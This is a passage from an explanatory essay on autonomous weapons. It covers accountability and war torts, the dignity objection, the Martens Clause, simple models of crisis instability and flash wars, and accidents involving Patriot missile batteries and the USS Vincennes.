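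Human Rights Watch (2015) emphasises that failing to convict anyone loses the deterrent effect of punishment and denies victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. But convicting the colonel would achieve little of this, because she took the care the law requires. Other officers would have no mistake to learn from, and the families would see an innocent person condemned. Sparrow recognises that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for what she could not control, and Crootof thinks nobody *should* be criminally liable in such cases.

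A human pilot who honestly mistook the bus for a tank would not be a war criminal either. Autonomy makes more difference in Sparrow's own example, where it would leave no culprit for a killing that would normally have one.

### Accidents without a culprit

Simpson and Müller argue that societies already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. An engineer designs a bridge to survive most floods, but a once-in-300-years storm destroys it and people die. If a stronger bridge would have cost too much to be worth building, nobody did anything wrong. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. An engineer, user or regulator is to blame if a system fails under conditions it should have withstood, but perhaps nobody is if the conditions were more extreme.

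They apply the same idea to weapons. Using a robot that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants could in principle be permissible, and nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths. But they require that the robot put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

Simpson and Müller argue that using robots can be fair even though one side's soldiers escape all danger while the other side's civilians do not. In their example, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11 but raise the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Those people could reasonably object that they were being put in more danger to make everyone else safer. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the other half, with 10 expected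 deaths. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Robots would be like this second policy if they protected civilians somewhat and soldiers completely.

It is uncertain whether autonomous weapons would protect civilians. An autonomous drone that makes half as many mistakes per mission as a human crew will still kill more civilians if it flies three times as many missions. And if remote-controlled weapons were safer, the requirement to keep the risk to civilians as low as technology allows would rule out autonomous ones.

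Another reply, from Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem by spreading responsibility more widely. The general who approved the drone, the officer who wrote the rules for its use and the colonel who launched it could each answer for their own part. This makes sense for inquiries, demotions and public explanations, but if all of them were careful, there is still no one to hold criminally responsible.

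### Making someone pay

The families might try to sue the manufacturer for product liability, but they would usually have to show that a defect caused the injury. The drone may not have had a defect in the legal sense, since it met its specifications and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. The families also have no contract with the manufacturer and may live in an enemy country. Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war", although an army could sue its supplier over a bad product. He contrasted this with self-driving cars, where companies such as Volvo intend to accept full responsibility for accidents.

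States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. Under international law, a state must make full reparation for a violation of the laws of war that is attributable to it, even if no individual is guilty. A weapon's autonomy does little to prevent this. Crootof argues that an autonomous drone's actions are attributable to the state that fielded it, whether the drone is more like a soldier or a bomb.

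It is difficult to get states to accept responsibility. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

Crootof proposes creating "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which an injured person can claim compensation. States would be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so they would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. States control how these weapons are designed and used, they can afford to compensate victims, and the cost might discourage them from using the weapons too freely. Crootof thinks states might accept such a rule because paying for an accident carries less shame than admitting to a crime.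 The United States already paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq, or their families, between 2001 and early 2007.

The 2016 proposal covers only serious violations of the laws of war. If the colonel took every feasible precaution, the attack on the bus may not have been a violation. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) describes this as a gap built into the law, because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer. That gap is much older than autonomous weapons. Strict liability would have to cover lawful accidents too in order to help the families on the bus.

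A rule like this would give the families much of what Sparrow wants for them. They would know which state had killed their relatives, and that state would owe them compensation. A rich country might treat the payments as a routine expense, and a country that rejected the court's authority might pay nothing. But these are problems with enforcing liability, and a ban would depend on the cooperation of the same states.

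### Death by algorithm

Compensation does not answer the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Asaro bases his demand for human judgement partly on the human rights to life and due process, so the demand would apply to police forces and border guards as well as armies.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, distinguishes between whether machines *can* target people properly and whether they *should*. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and accepts that machines might do better, as Arkin hopes. But he would not let machines choose which people to kill without meaningful human control, even if they became better than humans at targeting and could save many lives.

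The idea is that a person facing death is owed someone's consideration. A soldier with a sentry in his sights may feel pity, or notice that the sentry is very young, and decide not to shoot, which a machine cannot do. Human Rights Watch writes that algorithms "reduce people to data points". *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners put this argument first. One advantage is that a better camera would not answer it, though it might answer the objection that machines cannot recognise civilians. Some governments have used the same reasoning in the CCW talks, according to the ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapon systems*.

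In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) objected that the same is true of widely accepted weapons. Artillery gunners may kill a soldier 20 kilometres away by typing in coordinates, without ever seeing him or thinking about his life in particular. It is hard to see why dying in a drone attack would be less dignified.

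Defenders can reply that dignity depends on how the decision is made, not on how the death feels. The gunners at least decided to fire at a particular place because they believed the enemy was there. This distinguishes artillery from a munition that searches a city for hours for people to attack. It distinguishes artillery less clearly from the colonel's drone, which she sent to a road where she expected tanks. Defenders can also accept the comparison and condemn some older weapons, as Sparrow does with anti-personnel mines.

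But if dignity requires real consideration, human approval may not be enough. An officer who approves a list of targets at a few seconds each has hardly considered their lives. Heyns can reply that this is not *meaningful* control. Whether a weapon is acceptable would then depend on how carefully people approve its targets, and some semi-autonomous weapons would be unacceptable too.

The hardest question is how many deaths we should accept to protect dignity. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians while capturing a city and machines would kill 50. Banning the machines would result in 50 more deaths, and most civilians in the city would probably prefer the machines. Heyns would still reject them. People who think rights can give way when enough lives are at stake will find this hard to accept. Better evidence about accuracy cannot settle the disagreement, because Heyns already assumes the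 machines are more accurate.

*Crimes of Dispassion* suggests that autonomous weapons also harm the people who use them, because killing becomes routine and officially approved, which wears down their moral restraint. This version of the argument is easier to test, because if it is right, armies that adopt the weapons should become more willing to kill.

### The Martens Clause

Campaigners have sought a legal basis for these moral objections in the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it in 1899 to break a deadlock between large and small powers over the treatment of people under occupation. Under its modern form, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in situations that no treaty covers. The clause appears in the Geneva Conventions and the preamble to the CCW.

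Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons violate the principles of humanity because machines feel no compassion and cannot appreciate the value of a life. It argued that they also violate the public conscience, citing widespread opposition in surveys, open letters from experts and the statements of many governments. By July 2018, 26 states supported a ban.

Experts disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some read it as a reminder that custom still applies where treaties are silent, which adds little here because there is no established custom against autonomous weapons. Others consider it an independent source of law, so that a weapon that offends humanity or the public conscience is unlawful even without a treaty. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought it should guide the interpretation of unclear rules. If the law is unclear on the disputed question of whether an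 autonomous attack begins at launch or when the weapon dives at its target, his approach would favour the reading that better protects people.

The second reading would help campaigners most, but it is the hardest to apply. Countries with large militaries, including Britain, have opposed a ban, and no court can easily decide whose conscience counts. The clause has been more useful as a reason to write new law. It featured in the negotiations that led states to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, and Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons too.

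### What these arguments would prohibit

The accountability argument supports better liability rules more clearly than it supports a ban. If states had to pay compensation for every civilian their autonomous weapons wrongly killed, and officers remained criminally liable for reckless deployments, few wrongful deaths would leave no one accountable. Sparrow's objection would still apply to machines so independent that their commanders no longer control them, but the standard definition of an autonomous weapon requires far less independence than that.

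If the dignity argument succeeds, it rules out letting even a perfectly accurate machine choose to kill an enemy soldier. The argument is the main moral basis for proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The argument gives no clear reason to prohibit attacks on equipment with nobody inside. Intercepting a rocket, for example, violates nobody's dignity. Heyns sets aside the use of force against objects because he is concerned with the rights of people. Tanks and warships are harder to classify, because a weapon may be programmed to recognise only the vehicle but will also kill the crew. A ban that covered only weapons designed to detect human bodies would leave those crews unprotected, even though the moral objection applies to them too.

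Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, try to combine moral duties with concern for consequences. They put duties to people first, and so would prohibit autonomy in lethal weapons. Where no such duty applies, they consider the effects on peace and security. They would allow full autonomy in some defences against rockets and other objects, but restrict weapons that could destabilise relations between states, even if those weapons killed nobody. For example, a swarm of drones might destroy an enemy's unstaffed radar stations during a crisis. There would be no victim whose dignity had been violated and no killing for a court to investigate, but the enemy might still go to war in response.

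## The theory that autonomy makes crises less stable

The patrol boat in the disputed strait could fire a shot that is legal under the laws of war and still start a war that neither government wanted. The theory behind this worry goes back at least to 1960, when the American economist Thomas Schelling wrote about what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who is also holding a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or because he thinks the other has the same fear about him.

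Critics of autonomous weapons think the weapons would put governments in this position more often and give them less time to get out of it.

### Why a state might strike first

A simple model makes the argument easier to examine. All its numbers are invented. Two states are in a crisis, and neither wants a war. If one of them strikes first, the war costs it *a*. If it waits and the other side strikes, the war costs it *b*, which is larger because it loses forces in the opening attack. If it waits and nobody strikes, it pays nothing. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting then costs *p* × *b* on average, so the state does better by striking if

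*p* > *a*/*b*

With *a* = 60 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.6, so a government would strike first only if it thought an attack was more than 60% likely. Suppose both states then acquire drone swarms that can destroy much of the enemy's force in the opening minutes. The loss from striking first falls to 20 while the loss from being struck stays at 100, so the threshold drops to 0.2. If a false alarm then raises one government's estimate to 0.3, its expected loss from waiting is 30. That is more than the 20 it would lose by striking, so it strikes and starts a war. Before the swarms, it would have lost 60 by striking, so the same false alarm would have led it to wait.

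The fear is reciprocal because each government knows that the other is making the same calculation. A radar fault might raise the first state's estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.05 to 0.15. The first state doesn't strike, but it puts its forces on alert. Its neighbour sees the alert, raises its own estimate to 0.18 and moves its drones forward. The first state sees the drones and raises its estimate to 0.25. If the threshold for striking is 0.2, it now attacks. If the threshold were 0.6, the two governments could go on alarming each other for a while and still have time to talk.

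The threshold rises again if an attacker cannot destroy the other side's ability to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Suppose each state has missile submarines that the other cannot find. A state that strikes first then loses nearly as much as one that is struck first, perhaps 95, so the threshold is 0.95. Each side also knows that the other has little to gain from attacking, so *p* is lower. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Schelling's point that a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could wipe out the other's means of retaliation with a surprise attack.

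The model leaves out other options that real governments have, such as dispersing their forces, calling the other capital or waiting an hour. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that preemptive wars almost never happen, so governments may also be more patient than the model implies. The model is more useful for judging how a new weapon affects a crisis. A weapon makes a crisis more dangerous if it reduces what a government loses by striking first, increases what it loses by being struck, or leads governments to think an attack is more likely than it is.

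### Less time to check an alarm

During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. The causes included sunlight on clouds and a training tape that someone accidentally fed into the warning system. Altmann and Sauer point out that people checked these warnings and held back. They had time because bombers would have taken hours to arrive and missiles 10 to 30 minutes.

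Another example, with invented numbers, shows how much a check can change the decision. Before any alarm, a government puts the chance of an attack in the next hour at 1 in 100. Its warning system detects 90 percent of real attacks but also gives a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet hours. Over 10,000 such hours, 100 attacks would produce 90 correct alarms, and 9,900 quiet hours would produce 198 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore 90 in 288, or about 0.31, so a government with a threshold of 0.2 would strike. If it has time to consult a second, independent sensor of the same quality and that sensor detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.04, and the government waits.

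Two swarms facing each other at close range might have only a fraction of a second to react. Altmann and Sauer expect that the software would have to evade or counter-attack within that time, before anyone could check a second sensor.

A navy might accept this danger because slower weapons lose battles. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Each side could hand control to machines for fear that the other would do so first, even if both preferred to keep people in charge.

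Time pressure also affects the people who still make decisions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, reviews both sides of the debate in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that hurried leaders are more likely to rely on quick intuition than on slow deliberation. They may also fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they never get to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. So a government could keep a person in every decision and still decide badly because the battle had become too fast.

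### Rival algorithms and the flash war

Programs that work sensibly alone can produce absurd results when they interact. Altmann and Sauer recount that in April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed. Such increases can happen without a bug in either program. If one program always sets its price 1 percent below its competitor's and the other always sets its price 25 percent above, each round of changes raises both prices by about 24 percent.

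Rival patrol boats could get into a similar loop. One navy might program its boats to point their targeting radar at any warship within three kilometres. The other might program its boats to fire if two targeting radars have tracked them for more than five seconds. Each rule may work well in exercises. But if two boats from the first navy come within three kilometres of one from the second, both will track it with their radar, and it will open fire after five seconds, although neither navy meant to start a fight. The navies could find the problem by testing their boats together, but rivals don't share their software.

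The extreme case is a flash war, in which machines react to each other so quickly that people can hardly keep the fighting from growing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave this description in an interview with Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. The term recalls the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging.

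Whether an exchange of fire grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side's weapons return fire. If they respond every two seconds and each shot provokes an average of 1.5 shots in return, the tenth response comes 20 seconds after the first shot and consists of about 58 shots. If each shot provokes an average of half a shot, because the software often makes the weapons evade instead of firing back, the first shot leads to only one more on average. Designers can therefore reduce the danger on their own side, but whether the exchange grows depends on the combined response of both sides' weapons.

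A real exchange would also run out of weapons, because only those already in range and with permission to fire could take part, and neither government could send more within 20 seconds. A flash war would probably begin as a very short battle. People in both governments would then still have to decide whether they were at war, after ships had been sunk and with little idea of who had started the fighting.

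Stock exchanges can suspend trading automatically when prices move too fast. Altmann and Sauer note that this works because an authority can enforce the same rules on every trader. Nobody has that power over two hostile states. The flash war remains a hypothesis. The trading examples show that fast programs can drive each other to extremes, but not how often armed programs would do so or whether governments would treat the result as a war.

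### Weapons that reward attacking first

Small drones can attack from many directions at once, and the loss of some doesn't stop the rest. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones that made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation in flight. Fighter jets can release such drones. Each could carry at most a few hundred grams, but Altmann and Sauer argue this would be enough to damage sensitive equipment or assassinate a political leader.

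Suppose a commander has 500 attack drones in containers on a quay. They could cripple the enemy's fleet, but a single missile could destroy them all. If she waits, she may lose the drones and the advantage they offer, which increases her loss from being struck first. If that loss rises from 100 to 150 while the loss from striking first stays at 60, the probability of enemy attack above which striking first is the better choice falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, expects more of these use-them-or-lose-them situations between nuclear powers as swarms gain range, numbers and coordination.

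The pressure to attack first depends heavily on where the drones are. If the commander had scattered them among 50 barns, one missile would destroy only ten, and she could wait. A scattered force of cheap drones might survive a surprise attack better than a few expensive jets at one airfield. A swarm waiting within reach of the enemy would probably create pressure to attack first, but not every swarm would.

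Altmann and Sauer also worry about deliberate attacks. A government that sends uncrewed weapons risks none of its own soldiers, which makes using force politically easier, especially in a democracy. Drones can be cheap, and swarms are hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these factors is radically new and that a cheap weapon isn't necessarily used more often, but they argue that the combination gives a strong incentive to attack first.

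In the model, this makes *a* smaller. If leaders expect to gain from a war they start, *a* becomes negative, and they will attack however unlikely they think they are to be attacked. This would no longer be Schelling's problem, because they would not be acting out of fear. Proof of the neighbour's peaceful intentions would not prevent such an attack and might even encourage it.

### Signals that are hard to read

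In a crisis, governments watch each other's forces for clues about what will happen next. Autonomous weapons could make those clues harder to interpret. An autonomous drone may look the same as a remote-controlled one, since the difference could be a single software setting. When an uncrewed boat turns sharply towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain cannot tell whether an officer ordered the turn or the boat's software triggered it.

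Horowitz and colleagues quote Michael Carl Haas, who called the software an additional actor in the crisis, though a tightly constrained one. The software's behaviour may also lag behind its government's wishes. A president might decide at noon to de-escalate, while boats out of radio contact continue to follow the aggressive instructions they received at dawn. The neighbouring country would then see aggression that the president no longer intended.

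Horowitz notes that a state may also struggle to show afterwards that a software failure was an accident. A state that fired on purpose may claim that it fired by mistake. A third country could also hack one side's weapon and use it to attack the other, hoping to profit from the fight. Horowitz and colleagues call this catalytic escalation.

Some governments might welcome a loss of control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) argues that a state could make its nuclear threats more credible by handing the launch decision to a machine. If a leader threatens nuclear war over a small territory, her enemy may not believe her, because carrying out the threat could destroy her own country. That risk wouldn't stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to. The paper compares the tactic to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the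 steering wheel out of the car. The other driver must then swerve to avoid a crash.

Conventional weapons might work similarly, though Schwartz and Horowitz leave that question to future research. A state could announce that its boats will fire at any ship that crosses a line and that nobody can call them off. A neighbour that believes the announcement will probably stay away, but the boats will also fire at a ship that crosses the line because its navigation has failed. Such a threat can prevent a planned attack while making an accidental war more likely, and if both states use the tactic, neither can back down. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they don't recommend such systems, which they regard as very dangerous.

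### Threats to nuclear forces

In the most serious version of the theory, weapons without nuclear warheads frighten a nuclear power. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack missile launchers, command systems, or vulnerable parts such as antennas and air intakes. They argue that the mere possibility of such attacks would make nuclear rivals more nervous, without claiming that an attacker would trust drones to destroy a whole arsenal.

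Such an attack could also happen unintentionally. During a conventional war, one country's autonomous weapon might destroy a regional command post without that country knowing that the post also carries orders to nuclear forces. The government that lost the post might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to follow. If its leaders believed they were losing the means to give orders, they might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

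Horowitz and colleagues expect that a government with this fear might put its missiles on higher alert, let field commanders launch them without further orders, or automate part of the launch process. Each step would make it harder for an enemy to disarm the country by surprise, but would also make an unwanted launch easier.

A weaker state might also rely more on nuclear weapons if autonomous weapons gave its rival a large advantage in conventional war. Horowitz and colleagues note that Russia and Pakistan have indicated that they might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war they were losing. But much of the technology comes from commercial companies, so it could spread to weaker states, which might then catch up and feel less need for nuclear weapons.

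### How much of this is due to autonomy?

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence and stability because they may operate faster and may reduce human control over battlefield choices. Critics often discuss these two features together with large numbers, low prices and the absence of a crew, which remote-controlled drones can have too. One way to separate them is to ask which features would remain if a person had to approve every shot.

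| Danger | Main cause | If a person had to approve every shot |
|---|---|---|
| No time to check an alarm | Speed and short distances | Smaller, provided the person has time to think |
| Runaway reactions between algorithms | Autonomy on both sides | Mostly gone |
| Pressure to use weapons before losing them | Numbers, distance and vulnerable bases | Still there |
| Cheaper resort to force | No crew and low prices | Still there |
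| Unclear signals | Autonomy, and doubt about which weapons have it | Partly there, since rivals cannot see the approval |
| Threats to nuclear forces | Better sensors, accuracy and numbers | Mostly still there |

The argument against autonomy itself is therefore narrower than the argument against drone swarms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the US military journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, makes the related argument that AI is unlikely to transform strategy on its own and will mainly reinforce the destabilising effects of existing weapons. Very fast missiles, for example, shorten a government's decision time whether or not they are autonomous.

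The causes are hard to separate completely because very large swarms need a good deal of autonomy. A navy could hardly find 1,000 pilots for 1,000 drones. But the swarms may need autonomy only to fly and coordinate. A person could still decide when a swarm attacks, though this would do little to reduce the pressure to use it early.

Altmann and Sauer themselves don't expect these escalation mechanisms to operate when only one side has autonomous weapons, because the mechanisms depend on two sides' algorithms reacting to each other. The theory therefore mainly concerns rivals with similar technology, such as the United States and China. Autonomous weapons may make it easier for a strong state to attack a weak one, but that is a concern about aggression more than about crisis stability.

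### Military caution and missing evidence

Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt the pessimistic view, mostly concerning nuclear forces. He thinks many of its arguments assume armed forces will behave foolishly. Militaries want their weapons to work, they test them, and they especially want to control those that could destroy cities. In 2016, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said of the planned B-21, "I like the man in the loop". In 2022, the United States promised as a matter of policy to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

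This is a good reply to stories in which a government gives a computer control of its whole arsenal. It is less reassuring about the patrol boat, because governments are likely to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons, as Horowitz and colleagues themselves observe. A navy's own tests also would not cover an encounter with the neighbour's boats.

Horowitz also argues that leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis, and so have reason not to commit to automatic responses. A year earlier, he and Schwartz had described how a leader might gain from making such a commitment. The two claims are compatible, since cautious leaders may avoid a commitment that reckless ones find useful. But together they make it hard to predict how governments in general will behave.

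Horowitz's own theory is that the danger changes over time. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and stop looking for errors, a tendency known as automation bias. After disappointments, they trust it less than they should, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were available. With experience, people's expectations eventually match the technology's performance. Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for stability. In the second, officers might ignore a reliable system that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

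If he is right, the same software could be dangerous in 2030 and helpful in 2045, which weakens any claim that autonomy always makes crises less stable. It also suggests that governments should be especially careful with autonomous weapons when enthusiasm for them is highest.

Horowitz thinks the lack of evidence makes it hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability. This uncertainty also applies to his optimistic arguments. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. That record is encouraging, but it comes almost entirely from crises in which people had minutes or hours to think.

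### Confidence in striking back

Horowitz's most important argument is that the more confident a nuclear power is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A country with well-hidden submarines gains little from an automatic launch system and would risk a catastrophic error, but one that fears losing its few missiles in the first ten minutes may think the risk worthwhile.

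This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the most sensitive parts of the nuclear system. Horowitz suspects that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to use it there. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Vladimir Putin spoke about in 2018. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that at 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. If Russia could not recall it, the torpedo might destroy New York after the two governments had agreed to end the war.

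The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order or stage a coup. An autocrat could see automation as a way to keep control of nuclear weapons among a few loyal people, even if it increased the risk of an accident.

According to this argument, the danger depends on what governments fear as well as on what machines can do. If so, a rule against automated launch would be easiest to negotiate with the countries that need it least, and Horowitz concedes that insecure states may be less willing to sign one. The argument is weaker if autonomous weapons could find and destroy another country's nuclear forces, because they might then destroy the confidence that makes states cautious.

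The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear arsenals easier to attack. Mobile missile launchers survive mainly because an enemy doesn't know where they are. Lieber and Press argue that satellites passing overhead every 24 minutes and long-range drones could together track them. Horowitz and colleagues reply that this assumes the sensors keep working and can tell launchers from decoys. An attacker must also hit a launcher before it moves or fires.

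The attacker would have to do this for every launcher at nearly the same moment. If a country had 50 launchers and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. On average, two or three would survive, and a single missile could destroy a city.

Submarines are even harder to target. Small underwater drones have weak batteries and can detect a submarine only at short range, so searching even a small part of the ocean would take a great many of them. Radio works badly underwater, so a drone that found a submarine would have difficulty reporting it or handing it over to another drone, and the submarine may escape before a weapon arrives. An attacker could save effort by watching narrow passages, but Horowitz and colleagues say that only British and Chinese submarines need to use them to reach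 their main targets, and China also has mobile missiles on land.

These are strong reasons to doubt that drones will soon make a disarming attack practical, but some danger remains because governments act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders wrongly concluded that American drones could follow every Chinese submarine, they might put their other missiles on alert. Convincing them otherwise could be difficult, since the United States would not want to reveal exactly how well its drones can track submarines.

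### Lost drones and better sensors

Another argument against the pessimists is that governments can tolerate losing machines more easily than losing people. When an enemy shoots down a crewed aircraft, there may be a funeral, prisoners or public demands for revenge. A government that loses a drone can complain and send another. It can also order the drone not to shoot first. In the model, losing machines instead of people lowers *b*, the harm from being struck. If *b* falls from 100 to 70 while *a* stays at 60, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.86.

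But an enemy may shoot at drones more readily for the same reason, and their owner may send them on riskier missions. Suppose two countries used to have 10 serious incidents a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war. With drones they have 30, each with a 0.4 percent chance. The expected number of wars falls from 0.2 a year to 0.12. With 60 incidents, it would rise to 0.24. Theory alone does not show which number of incidents is more realistic. The argument also applies only to the loss of drones, and an autonomous boat that sinks a crewed ship has killed people.

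Autonomy might also give leaders more time. Modern sensors collect more data than people can examine, and software can search it quickly. Horowitz argues that detecting a missile launch sooner would give a president more time to consider a response. Horowitz and colleagues add that leaders who could see an enemy's forces clearly would have less reason to fear the worst. A state that knew its rival was watching would also have less hope of taking that rival by surprise.

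A more accurate warning system can make a patient government more likely to strike on a false alarm. The warning system in the earlier example gave 198 false alarms in 10,000 hours. If that number fell to about 20, 90 out of 110 alarms would be real, and the chance of attack after an alarm would be 0.82. A government with a threshold of 0.2 would strike after either system's alarms, but with the new system it would make only about a tenth as many mistaken strikes. A more patient government, with a threshold of 0.6, would wait after the old system's alarms but might act on the new one's, including the false ones. If it first checked the second sensor and that sensor detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.32, and it would wait. Even a very good warning system is therefore safer if leaders use the time it gives them to check.

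Leaders may lose the time they gain from automation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation can help when one side uses it to react faster but can do harm when both sides do. A system that detects an attack two minutes earlier gives a president two more minutes to think. If similar software lets her rival prepare and launch an attack three minutes faster, she has one minute less than she started with.

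## Accidents with automated systems

Nobody has recorded a flash war, so people who worry about one have to rely on accidents with older automated systems as evidence. They often cite four cases: American Patriot missiles shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, the US warship *Vincennes* destroying an Iranian airliner in 1988, a false warning of nuclear attack in the Soviet Union in 1983, and the stock-market flash crash of 2010. The second Patriot shootdown is the only one of these incidents in which a missile launched without anyone having decided to fire it.

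### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. A person must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot air-defence battery classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The American crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

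The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of causes. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending jet fit them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. Simpler identification codes might have helped, but the battery had not loaded them, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*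 (2004).

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy system. Nobody was hurt. The incident resembles the imagined encounter between rival patrol boats, in which one side shoots because the other side's radar is tracking it.

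John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted to check each target again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

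The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none caused any damage. But the coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties within range of some 60 Patriot units, so the software had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

Even a tiny error rate matters when radars observe friendly aircraft far more often than missiles. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions, nine times at missiles and twice at friendly aircraft. A hypothetical error rate of one in a million would give the same proportion if the radars observed friendly aircraft two million times. The software would report two false missiles along with the nine real ones, so about 18 percent of its alarms would be false even though it classified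 friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999 percent of the time.

The Army's own tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to operate at much lower altitudes, in crowded skies where mistakes were far more likely.

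### The *Vincennes*

The Patriot crews accepted incorrect information from their systems, while the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from theirs.

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft appeared on its radar. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes later the captain decided to fire, and two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship.

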